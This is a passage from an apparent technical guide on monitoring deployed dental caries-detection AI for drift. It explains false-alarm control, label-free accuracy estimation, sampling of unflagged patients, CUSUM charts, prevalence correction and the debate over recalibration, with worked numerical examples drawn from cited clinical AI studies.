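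Repeated tests cause false alarms whatever the batch size. A clinic that runs one test a week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, and has a 93% chance of at least one. Testing many characteristics at once has the same effect. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* compared 22 patient characteristics at each step, and its monitor gave scattered alerts even before anything had changed. The alerts also didn't match the size of the real drift, and PPV fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without a reliable warning.

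Stricter limits reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. Suppose a clinic tests three outputs every month, or 36 tests a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, it can divide 5% by 36, which gives a p-value limit of 0.0014. The gap between batches then has to be 40% larger to cause an alarm. (Control charts, which can also track confirmed cases, are another way to hold false alarms below a chosen rate without too much delay, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains.)

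In a small clinic, missed alarms are the bigger problem. The next table assumes 2,000 reference patients, a starting prevalence of 40%, and the sensitivity and specificity from the example. It also assumes the largest gap in outputs is at the 0.50 threshold. The last column shows how far prevalence must fall before a single test at the 5% level has roughly an even chance of detecting the drop.

| Current patients | Limit for D | Fall in prevalence |
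|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 26 points |
| 100 | 0.14 | 19 points |
| 500 | 0.07 | 9 points |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 6 points |

A clinic that X-rays 100 patients a month would probably miss a fall from 40% to 25% in any one month. It could detect smaller changes by combining five months of patients, but would learn of them later. With the stricter limit for 36 tests a year, even 500 patients would be enough to detect only falls of about 13 points or more. Kore and colleagues also consider this trade-off between frequent and sensitive tests unavoidable, and suggest basing the choice partly on how much the model affects patients' care. Pooling patients with those of similar practices would also help, as it does in a local test.

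### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods estimate the accuracy itself from the model's confidence. The simplest assumes that the predicted probabilities are correct. If four flagged patients have outputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75, so about three of the four should have caries, and the estimated PPV is 75%. The same calculation for unflagged patients estimates how many are healthy, and the two results together give estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

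This works only if the probabilities are calibrated for the current patients, and they no longer are once prevalence falls. In the clinic where prevalence has fallen to 10%, the true PPV is 0.49. But every flagged patient has an output above 0.50, so the estimated PPV must also be above 0.50, which is too high.

Other methods use labelled reference cases to adjust the estimate. Suppose a model was right for 88% of reference patients. One method finds the confidence level that the model exceeded for 88% of those patients. If the model exceeds that level for only 80% of current patients, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Another method subtracts the fall in average confidence from the reference accuracy. If average confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.84, the estimated accuracy would be 82%.

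In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) extended both methods to PPV, sensitivity and specificity by treating flagged and unflagged cases separately. They trained models for three conditions on each of three public chest X-ray collections, then estimated each model's performance on all three collections. Across the methods, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the training collection and about 5 points on images from the others. PPV estimates were very inaccurate when they used the models' probabilities without adjustment, and much better with the adjusted methods.

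They then varied the prevalence of fluid around the lung from 5% to 95%. All the methods performed worse as prevalence moved away from the original 38%. The methods that tracked the changes in PPV also wrongly showed changes in sensitivity and specificity, which had stayed the same. Simpler versions estimated sensitivity and specificity correctly, but not PPV. The team recommends using these estimates together with tests that detect and identify the shift.

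In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's confidence separately for each diagnosis, because models are often overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. They tested a combination of such methods on two sets of everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions from several institutions.

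| Average error of the estimate | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 points | 15.8 points |
| PPV | 27.3 points | 24.1 points |

An error of 3 points in accuracy may be acceptable, but an error of 16 points in sensitivity is about as large as the failures a dental clinic wants to detect. Li and colleagues designed the method mainly for changes in equipment. They advise using it where disease patterns are similar and the definition of disease has not changed, and it works best when prevalence is similar. A clinic where disease patterns have changed may not meet those conditions.

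*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* describes a related method for tabular data instead of images, which might suit models that predict caries from questionnaires. This method too assumes that the same answers still imply the same risk.

If the clinic knows about a change in advance, the maker may be able to simulate it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) used chest X-rays modified to simulate a different scanner or patient sex. The predicted changes in performance correlated with the real ones at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method. The effects of changes in patients were harder to predict than those of changes in scanners. A dental maker could try something similar before its customers switch to a new sensor, but simulating a new disease pattern would be harder.

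Li and colleagues acknowledge that estimating performance from unlabelled data requires assumptions about what has stayed the same. The dental example shows why, because a flagged share of 17.5% could mean a sensitivity of either 85% or 29%. Li and colleagues recommend diagnosing a small sample of the new cases to check the estimate when a shift may have changed how often confident predictions are right.

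## Track accuracy over time with confirmed diagnoses

A clinic that diagnoses a sample of its new cases can measure the model's accuracy directly. To track accuracy over time, the clinic has to repeat the measurement, choosing and diagnosing patients the same way each time, because a change in either method can look like drift.

### Sources of confirmed diagnoses

| Source | Usual wait | Patients it covers |
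|---|---|---|
| Findings when a dentist opens the tooth | Days to weeks | Those a dentist decides to treat |
| Later X-rays | Six months to three years | Those who come back |
| Blinded review by other dentists | Days to weeks | Anyone with an X-ray |

The waits are rough, because they depend on appointments and on each patient's risk of caries.

Opening a tooth shows how deep a cavity goes, but dentists rarely drill into lesions confined to the enamel, so they confirm very little early caries this way. Because drilling also removes the evidence, the dentist should record the depth at once, ideally with a photograph.

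Dentists often repeat bitewings after 6 to 12 months in patients at high risk of caries, and after two or three years in those at low risk. Caries usually takes years to get through the enamel, so a deep lesion found six months after an X-ray that the AI didn't flag was probably already there, while one found after two years could be new. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues had a similar problem with hospital records. The diagnosis codes didn't show when a condition began, so they couldn't tell whether an alert came before or after it started.

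Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, used later scans to check commercial software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists had seen or suspected a clot on some routine scans, and a dedicated scan within 30 days confirmed 61 of these cases. The software had flagged 42 of the 61 on the routine scans. That share may not apply to all patients, because doctors order a second scan mainly for those they are worried about. Later dental X-rays have the same bias if worried patients return sooner.

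Blinded review is the most practical source for routine monitoring because it is quick and includes unflagged patients. However, reviewers miss early lesions that aren't visible on the X-ray, as in the micro-CT comparison. When a dentist later opens a reviewed tooth, the clinic can compare the reviewers' diagnosis with what the dentist finds.

### Why the sample must include unflagged patients

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have caries, and the model's sensitivity falls from 85% to 60%. The next table shows what the clinic would measure with two methods, assuming the reviewers' diagnoses are correct.

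| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with caries | 85 | 60 |
| Unflagged patients with caries | 15 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity, checking only flagged patients | 100% | 100% |
| Missed cases found by checking one in five unflagged patients | 3 | 8 |
| Estimated sensitivity with that sample | 85% | 60% |

If the clinic checks only flagged patients, every case of caries it confirms is one the model found, so sensitivity appears to be 100% no matter how many cases the model misses. PPV would fall from 49% to 40%, but the clinic could easily attribute that to caries becoming rarer.

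A random sample of unflagged patients solves this. Each missed case in a one-in-five sample represents five in the whole group, so 3 becomes 15 and 8 becomes 40. This step is easy to forget, and adding the 3 cases to the 85 without multiplying them would overstate sensitivity at 97%.

The estimates are imprecise at first because they rest on few missed cases. After 1,000 patients, the 95% intervals are about 64% to 95% before the fall and 42% to 76% after it. After 4,000 patients, they narrow to 76% to 91% and 51% to 68%, and no longer overlap. If the software exports its probabilities, the clinic can make the estimates more precise by reading more of the X-rays just below the threshold, where many missed cases are likely to be. It could read half of those and a tenth of the rest, then multiply the missed cases found in the first group by 2 and those in the second by 10.

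Radiologists face the same problem with software that reports normal chest X-rays without a human reader. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the images the AI classified as normal. Reports of harm are an inadequate substitute, according to the paper, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

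### When the dentist has already seen the flag

The easiest diagnoses to obtain are already in the clinic's records, but the dentist usually recorded them with the software's output on the screen. Suppose the model flags 85 of the 100 patients with caries and 90 of the 900 without. Prompted by the flags, the dentist records caries in 80 of the 85 patients correctly flagged and 18 of the 90 false alarms. The dentist also finds caries in 9 of the 15 patients the model missed.

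According to these records, PPV is 98 out of 175, or 56%, and sensitivity is 98 out of 107, or 92%. The true values are 49% and 85%. If the model's true sensitivity then fell to 60% and the dentist behaved in the same way, the recorded sensitivity would be about 76%, so the clinic would see a fall of 16 points instead of 25.

Mansuri and colleagues faced this problem because the radiologists whose reports they used could see the software's flag for every scan. They expect the bias to favour the model, since a flag can prompt a radiologist to confirm a faint clot. They think it implausible that a missing flag would stop a radiologist from reporting a clot, because a clot is either visible or not. That argument is weaker for early caries, because dentists often disagree about faint shadows and a missing flag could well lead them to call a doubtful case healthy.

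Reliance on the software can also change over time. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked eight readers at two National Health Service sites to accept or reject AI findings on chest X-rays over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site, but at the other the fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers at the second site were senior trainees who fitted the task around their other duties, while those at the first were mostly experienced reporting radiographers working in dedicated sessions. Without independent diagnoses, the team couldn't tell whether the trainees were over-relying on the AI or had learned when to trust it. A clinic that measures accuracy by how often its dentists agree with the software would have the same problem.

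The simplest remedy is for the dentist to record a diagnosis before turning on the software's output. If that slows appointments too much, the clinic can do it for a random sample of patients, or give their X-rays to a blinded reviewer.

Extracting diagnoses from written notes introduces its own errors. Mansuri and colleagues used a language model to turn radiologists' reports into labels, and it agreed with experts 97% of the time. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that even the remaining errors can distort the tested AI's measured performance. Suppose the language model wrongly labels 2% of healthy dental patients as having caries. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, that adds 18 false cases to the 100 real ones, and measured sensitivity drops from 85% to 74%. At 5% prevalence, it drops to 64%. Measured sensitivity can therefore fall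 when disease becomes less common, even if the AI and the rate of labelling errors stay the same.

For models that predict future caries, successful prevention also makes the predictions look too high. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that the more effective such a model is, the faster its performance will appear to decline. Withholding the predictions for a random group of patients would give an unbiased comparison, but the clinic would have to justify withholding them ethically. The paper also suggests tracking an earlier outcome when the main one takes years. For a model that predicts cavities within three years, the earlier outcome could be new enamel lesions after one year.

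### Sensitivity, PPV and calibration each quarter

The clinic can calculate sensitivity and PPV every quarter and plot them with their intervals next to the results of the original local test. PPV is easier to follow. With 175 flags and a PPV of 49%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

If the software shows its probabilities, the clinic can also compare the observed number of cases with the predicted number, which is the sum of the probabilities for all patients. If the probabilities add up to 140 and the clinic estimates 100 cases, including those in the unflagged sample, the observed-to-predicted ratio is 100 / 140, or 0.71. A ratio below 1 means the model predicts too much disease.

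In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculated this ratio for a dental model over eight years. The model estimates whether a person has lost six or more permanent teeth from 19 survey answers on topics such as age, income, smoking and general health. The team trained it on a 2016 US telephone survey, then tested it without changing it on later rounds up to 2024.

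| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People with severe tooth loss | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| AUC | 0.864 | 0.850 |
| Observed-to-predicted ratio | 1.01 | 0.79 |

By 2024, the model predicted about 27% more cases than there were, yet the AUC had hardly fallen. Dividing the prevalence by the ratio of observed to predicted cases gives an average prediction of about 20% in 2016 and 21% in 2024. As with EuroSCORE, the average prediction didn't fall when the outcome became less common, which rules out a pure prevalence shift. When the team trained a new model on the 2024 data, smoking in particular had a different relationship with tooth loss.

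Lam and colleagues also applied the frozen model to a survey from 2015 to 2018 in which examiners counted the teeth. The ratio in that survey was 1.35, so the model predicted too little disease. The two surveys differ both in their participants and in how they measure tooth loss, so we can't attribute the gap to either difference alone. Still, switching the source of diagnoses halfway through monitoring would be risky.

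The ratio can be 1 even when predictions are too high for some patients and too low for others. To check for this, a statistician can fit the line

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds predicted by the model

where b is the calibration slope. For a well-calibrated model, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, the predictions are too extreme: patients with an output of 0.90 really have a 75% chance of caries, and those with an output of 0.10 have a 25% chance. A pure fall in prevalence from 40% to 10% would leave b at 1 and change a to −1.79, the logarithm of the factor of 1/6 in the odds correction. A slope that moves away from 1 is therefore a warning that adjusting for prevalence won't be enough. The slope takes many confirmed cases to estimate, so a small clinic might calculate it once a year.

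### A CUSUM chart for a fall in PPV

Quarterly accuracy figures vary by chance, and a clinic that waits for the end of the quarter finds a real change later than it could. Hospitals and factories use control charts to separate ordinary variation from real change. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence case by case, so it can detect a lasting change too small to stand out in any one batch.

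Suppose a clinic's PPV is normally 0.85, and it wants to know if PPV falls to 0.65. With the sensitivity and specificity used so far, that would happen if prevalence dropped from 40% to about 18%. A false alarm is 0.35 / 0.15, or 2.3 times, as likely after the fall as before it. A correct flag is 0.65 / 0.85, or 0.76 times, as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.85 and −0.27, roughly 3 to −1, which gives a simple rule:

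1. Start at 0.
2. Add 3 for each flag that turns out to be a false alarm.
3. Subtract 1 for each flag that turns out to be correct, but never go below 0.
4. Investigate when the score reaches a limit chosen in advance.

With a limit of 10, a run of 15 confirmed flags could look like this:

| Flag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
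| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

The score reaches 11 at the fifteenth flag, so the clinic investigates. The score falls by an average of 0.4 points per flag while PPV is 0.85, so it keeps returning to 0, but it rises by the same average at a PPV of 0.65.

A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fall. The next table gives averages for three limits, calculated from the scoring rule. The yearly figures are for a clinic with 40 flags a month.

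| Limit | Flags between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Flags needed to detect a fall to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 90% | 19 |
| 15 | 1,050 | 37% | 31 |
| 20 | 4,900 | 9% | 43 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer but only doubles the delay, so 20 is a sensible limit for this clinic. The delay in months is a little longer than the flag rate before the fall would suggest, because the model flags fewer patients when disease becomes rarer. With 100 patients a month, the clinic would have about 23 flags a month after the fall, so 43 flags would take nearly two months, plus the time to confirm the diagnoses. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With a limit of 15, detecting a fall to 0.75 takes an average of 87 flags.

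The chart assumes that every patient has the same chance of a false positive. If more children start coming to the clinic, the score may rise only because caries is rarer among them. To adjust for this, Luis and colleagues calculated an expected result for each patient from age and sex, then added up the differences between the actual and expected results. They ran 5,000 simulations to find a limit that gave the chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Their charts tracked the AI's findings without confirmed diagnoses, but the same adjustment works for PPV.

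A PPV chart can't detect missed disease, so the clinic needs a second chart for the unflagged sample. This chart rises by a large amount for each missed case and drops by a small amount for each healthy patient. It will take longer to show a change, since the sample in the earlier example had only three missed cases per 1,000 patients before the fall and eight after it.

### Deciding when to act

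An alarm means that something has probably changed, but the clinic still has to decide how urgent the change is. Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging a drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. They call a drift over 5 to 10 years gradual and one over days or weeks abrupt. Size can mean how much accuracy falls, how much calibration worsens or how many patients would receive different care. Impact includes legal and ethical consequences as well as clinical harm, so a small drift may matter if it affects one group of patients much more than others.

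The next table applies the scheme to two invented cases. In the first, the prevalence of caries in children falls from 20% to 10% over eight years, while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the second, prevalence stays at 10%, but an update to the sensor software lowers the model's sensitivity from 85% to 50%.

| | Slow fall in childhood caries | Sensor update |
|---|---|---|
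| Speed | Eight years | Days |
| Size | PPV falls from 0.68 to 0.49 | Sensitivity falls by 35 points |
| Cause | Less disease | Changed images |
| Impact per 1,000 patients | 10 more false alarms, 15 fewer missed cases | 35 more missed cases |
| Response | Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration | Stop relying on the software for that sensor and investigate at once |

These responses follow the expert group's suggestion that a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system may justify suspending it, while a slow, small one can wait for routine maintenance. A fast response doesn't have to be drastic. If new sensor software caused the drift, for example, the clinic may only need to go back to the old version.

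The slow fall would do more harm if the remaining lesions were mostly early. If sensitivity dropped to 60%, as in the earlier example, the model would miss 40 children per 1,000, up from 30 at the start. Even a clinic that knows why a drift is happening should measure its effect before deciding that it can wait.

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance, but they give no general numbers because the acceptable risk depends on how people use the model. A dental clinic might decide that sensitivity must be at least 80%. An estimate below 80% would be a warning, and an interval entirely below 80% would require action. In the earlier example, the interval of 42% to 76% after 1,000 patients would already require action. If the fall was sudden and the estimate is very low, the clinic shouldn't wait for the interval to narrow.

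*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes how a mammography programme kept a monthly count of examinations for which the AI gave no result or analyzed only some of the images. If either kind of failure exceeded 10%, the team advised the developer to investigate and update the model. This threshold covers only technical failures, so software could stay well below it and still miss cancers.

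Someone also has to review the charts. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes that hospitals set up units of clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and the model's developers to do this. The units would also track planned changes in the hospital, such as new treatment guidelines, because preparing for a change is easier than discovering its effects afterwards. Few dental practices could staff such a unit, but a dental school or a chain of clinics might run one for many practices.

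### Monitoring programmes in radiology

Even in radiology, much of the monitoring is still done by hand. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. The most common method was to compare the AI's past results with radiologists' reports. Few used statistical methods, and many said they lacked the time and staff. Most of their AI projects weren't yet in full clinical use.

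Mansuri and colleagues published some of the most detailed accuracy results for software in routine use. The results cover 30,678 scans for suspected lung clots at 17 facilities of one US health system between April 2023 and April 2025. Sensitivity was 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in the maker's test for US clearance, and PPV was 92.3%. The model found 99.3% of the largest clots but only 72.9% of those in the smallest vessels, so its overall sensitivity would fall if small clots became more common. The team left out about a quarter of the original scans because the reports described them as inconclusive or of poor quality. The results combine both years, so they don't show whether accuracy changed during that time.

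The Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 algorithms that its own staff developed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes daily, weekly and yearly checks, mostly of how often the algorithms run and whether they fail. Two algorithms had dropped to zero runs a week. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the algorithm. Another algorithm often failed on images from new CT scanners because the files were too large. Specialists then had to outline the arteries from scratch, which raised the typical turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. A dental clinic should count runs too, because if the software stops receiving X-rays from one room, staff could mistake the lack of flags for healthy teeth.

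The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares AI results with diagnoses extracted from radiologists' reports. According to the ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, each facility's agreement figures are updated monthly. The ACR also offers comparisons with similar facilities and national figures, which could help separate a local fault from a problem with the product. But if the radiologists saw the AI's output before writing their reports, the agreement rates will have the bias described above. The ACR's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) lists 12 uses that the registry supports, none of them dental, and gives no accuracy results. It also announces new guidance that imaging facilities should monitor for drift and set rules for stopping a model.

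Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that first runs each model without showing clinicians the results, then logs every prediction with the model's version. Luis and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that makes the platform, tested their monitoring service on past X-rays to simulate routine use. It raised alarms for only four kinds of finding across two AI products, and some of those may have been due to chance. At one of the two sites, the system deleted the data after 30 days, before the team had extracted them, so the team could check the images and AI results only at the other site. A dental clinic that may have to wait two years for a follow-up X-ray should keep the software's outputs for at least that long.

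No one appears to have published a comparable programme for a dental product in routine use, although makers and dental chains may monitor their software privately. Lam and colleagues came closest, but they tested a model on past surveys, without X-rays or patients in a clinic. They say the next step is silent testing on local data, before anyone uses the model to make decisions.

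## Correct, retrain or withdraw the model

Once the charts show a lasting loss of accuracy and the clinic has found a likely cause, it can choose a remedy. The table lists five, from least to most drastic.

| Remedy | Cause it suits | Data needed | Who can do it | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Outputs have moved up or down, but the ranking still holds | 100 or more confirmed cases, plus healthy patients | The clinic if the software has the setting, otherwise the maker | The remaining lesions are early ones, and a higher threshold misses them |
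| Correction for prevalence | Disease is more or less common but looks the same | The old and new prevalence | The maker, or a clinic that can see the probabilities | The images or the lesions have changed too |
| Recalibration | Probabilities are too high, too low or too extreme | Several hundred patients with confirmed diagnoses, flagged and unflagged | A statistician or the maker | The local diagnoses are wrong, or the cause is temporary |
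| Retraining | The model no longer recognizes disease in local patients | Hundreds or thousands of labelled images | The maker | The labels repeat the model's own errors, or the model gets worse on other patients |
| Suspension | A large or unexplained rise in missed disease | Only the alarm | The clinic | Dentists miss disease that the software would have found |

Changing the threshold, correcting for prevalence and recalibrating all leave the ranking of patients unchanged, so they can't fix a model that no longer ranks diseased patients above healthy ones.

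### Choosing a new threshold

This example uses the clinic where the prevalence of caries is 10% instead of the 40% in the training data. It assumes the model gives only three different outputs, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Model's output | Patients per 1,000 | Patients with caries | Output corrected for 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 78 | 60 | 0.77 |
| 0.68 | 97 | 25 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 825 | 15 | 0.02 |

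With the threshold at 0.50, the software flags 175 patients, of whom 85 have caries. If the clinic raises the threshold to 0.86, the software flags only the 78 patients in the top row. False alarms fall from 90 to 18 and PPV rises from 0.49 to 0.77, but the software misses 40 patients with caries instead of 15.

If dentists drill on the basis of a flag alone, the higher threshold is clearly better. Net benefit rises from −5 to 42 when a false alarm counts as much as a correct flag. If a flag only prompts a second look, and the clinic would accept nine false alarms for each correct flag, net benefit falls from 75 to 58. That clinic should keep the old threshold, even though half the flags it produces are wrong.

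The clinic or maker should choose the threshold on one group of patients and check it on another. It may also need a separate threshold for each machine, as in Grampian, where no single threshold could suit both software versions.

### Estimating an unknown prevalence

Correcting the probabilities requires an estimate of the new prevalence. The most reliable way to get one is to have dentists diagnose a random sample of patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that sampling each important group of patients separately can make the estimate more efficient.

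The model's outputs can give a faster estimate. The share of flagged patients is not itself an estimate of prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, warn that simply counting a model's positive results can be far off in either direction. In the example, 17.5% of patients get a flag but only 10% have caries. If sensitivity and specificity are known, we can solve the earlier formula for the flagged share to get the prevalence:

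π = (flagged share − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.175 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.10

With 500 patients, chance variation in the flagged share gives this estimate a margin of about 4 percentage points. Errors in specificity add to that. If the true specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the same flagged share would mean a prevalence of 12%, and if it were 0.88, about 7.5%. The formula gives a negative prevalence if, for example, only 5% of a large group of patients are flagged. In that case specificity can't still be 0.90, because false alarms alone would exceed 5%.

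*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, by Lipton, Wang and Smola, extends this calculation to any number of diagnoses. The authors call the method black-box shift estimation. They imagine a pneumonia model that normally finds the disease in 0.1% of patients and then, one January, in 5%. Their method starts from a table of how often the model gives each output for each true diagnosis, measured on labelled data. For software that sorts patients into healthy, early caries and advanced caries, one of the equations is:

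share with output "early" = P("early" | healthy) × π_healthy + P("early" | early) × π_early + P("early" | advanced) × π_advanced

Each output gives one such equation, so a computer can solve them together for the three prevalences. Dividing each new prevalence by the corresponding old one gives the weights for correcting or retraining the model. The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, and it works even if the software shows only its final categories.

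If caries is divided into stages, a change in the mix of stages counts as a prevalence shift. The method can then still work when the remaining lesions are mostly early, as long as lesions at each stage look the same as before. The training data must include every stage, and the model must be able to tell the stages apart at least some of the time.

### The expectation-maximisation method

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves instead of counting flags. Their procedure estimates the prevalence and corrects the predictions at the same time:

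1. Start with the prevalence in the training data, here 40%.
2. Apply the odds correction to every patient's original output, as if the current estimate were the new prevalence.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the 1,000 patients above, the first average is (78 × 0.95 + 97 × 0.68 + 825 × 0.10) / 1,000, or about 22%. The estimate then approaches the true prevalence of 10%.

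| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated prevalence | 40% | 22% | 15% | 12.5% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

Saerens and colleagues compared this with inverting the table of errors. They trained small neural networks on artificial data split equally between two classes, then applied them to sets of 1,000 cases with other proportions. When the true share was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average and the inversion 18.1%. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with their method and to 93.1% with the inversion. Using the true share would have raised it to 94.0%, so even rough estimates achieved most of the possible gain in accuracy.

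They also used three small medical datasets, reduced so that 20% of the test patients had the condition.

| True prevalence 20% | Expectation-maximisation | Inversion | Accuracy before and after expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% to 76.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% to 92.0% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% to 75.7% |

The inversion may have done worse partly because the team measured the error rates on the training data, where models usually make fewer mistakes. A clinic should instead use the error rates from its local test. Correcting the outputs slightly reduced accuracy when prevalence had not changed, so Saerens and colleagues recommend testing for a significant change in prevalence first.

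The method depends on calibrated probabilities, which image models often don't provide. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every log odds by the same number, which makes the outputs less extreme but can leave their average too high or too low. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* adds a constant for each class to remove that bias. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, expectation-maximisation with this addition significantly outperformed the inversion methods. The 2026 paper's own method did better still, but it was tested on handwritten digits and everyday objects, not medical images.

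Godau and colleagues tested such corrections on medical images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. Recalibrating for the new prevalence, which was known, reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. The results were similar when the team deliberately used slightly wrong prevalences. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

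### When the estimate is wrong

All these methods assume that diseased patients get the same outputs as before. In the earlier case where prevalence stayed at 40% but sensitivity fell to 29%, the flagged share was also 17.5%, so the inversion gives a prevalence of (0.175 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 10%, a quarter of the true figure.

Expectation-maximisation can fail in the same way. If the 1,000 outputs are the same as in the first table, it will also converge on 10%, because it uses only the outputs. Suppose 66 of the patients with an output of 0.95 now have caries, along with 49 of those at 0.68 and 285 of those at 0.10. Before the correction, the software finds 115 of the 400 patients with caries. Afterwards, it finds only 66, because the outputs of 0.68 become 0.26 and fall below the threshold.

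Igiraneza and colleagues' method gives both a single figure and an interval for the prevalence. The interval narrows when the model is better or there are more labelled cases. A narrow interval doesn't protect against this error, because the method relies on the same assumption, but reading a sample of unflagged X-rays does.

If the lesions themselves look different, calculation alone cannot correct the model's errors. Castro and colleagues note that correcting for a change in how a disease appears requires strong assumptions about what changed. The maker would need new, labelled examples.

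### Recalibration and its critics

Recalibration uses confirmed local diagnoses to adjust the model's predicted probabilities. The simplest version adds a constant to the log odds of every prediction so that the average predicted probability matches the observed disease rate. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log odds by the calibration slope.

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports that logistic recalibration generally worked better than changing only the average for a hospital model already in use in New York. Logistic recalibration needs more data, though, and even the constant alone is imprecise in a small clinic. With 100 cases among 1,000 patients and outputs like those in the table, a corrected probability of 0.26 could really be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.32.

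In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to recalibrating a model before anyone knows why it is wrong. They imagine that Hospital A has developed a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the model's probabilities don't fit its own data because the two hospitals' pathologists examine tumours differently. Hospital B could recalibrate the model, but whether anyone should use the new version depends on the circumstances.

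| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Hospital B's pathology is unusual | The original model in most places |
| Hospital A's pathology is unusual | The recalibrated model in most places |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever version matches the hospital's approach |
| There are three common approaches | A third version is needed as well |
| Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach | The original model, even at Hospital B |

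The same mistake could happen at a dental clinic that hires a dentist who charts every change in the enamel. If the maker raised the model's probabilities to match the new records, the predictions would reflect that dentist's charting habits and would be too high after the dentist left.

Swaminathan and colleagues also criticize the idea of adjusting models to "local needs", because nobody has defined how large a locality is. Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. Checking a sepsis model in each of the roughly 5,000 US hospitals with an intensive care unit would be impractical, because many of the units have fewer than five beds. Finding the cause of a model's errors can help many sites at once. For example, researchers found that a prostate cancer model gave the wrong weight to family history because research studies record every affected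 relative, while doctors in ordinary practice tend to note only striking cases. Any hospital can use that finding without repeating the study.

One argument for routine updating is that patients receive wrong predictions until the model is corrected. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues recommend considering recalibration whenever it could meaningfully improve a model's usefulness. They add that a miscalibrated model may cause avoidable harm even if using it is better than treating everybody or nobody. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, an article on cancer models, recommends monitoring for drift and planning for recalibration from the start, but cautions that fitting predictions to local outcomes can build existing inequalities in care into the model.

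Mishra and colleagues' criterion partly answers the objection about localities, because net benefit can be measured in the patients the model is used on. It doesn't solve the problem of bad labels, since a model fitted to one dentist's overdiagnosis will also appear more useful when scored against that dentist's diagnoses. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked into the cause. They acknowledge that time and data are limited, but think even a partial explanation is enough for an informed adjustment.

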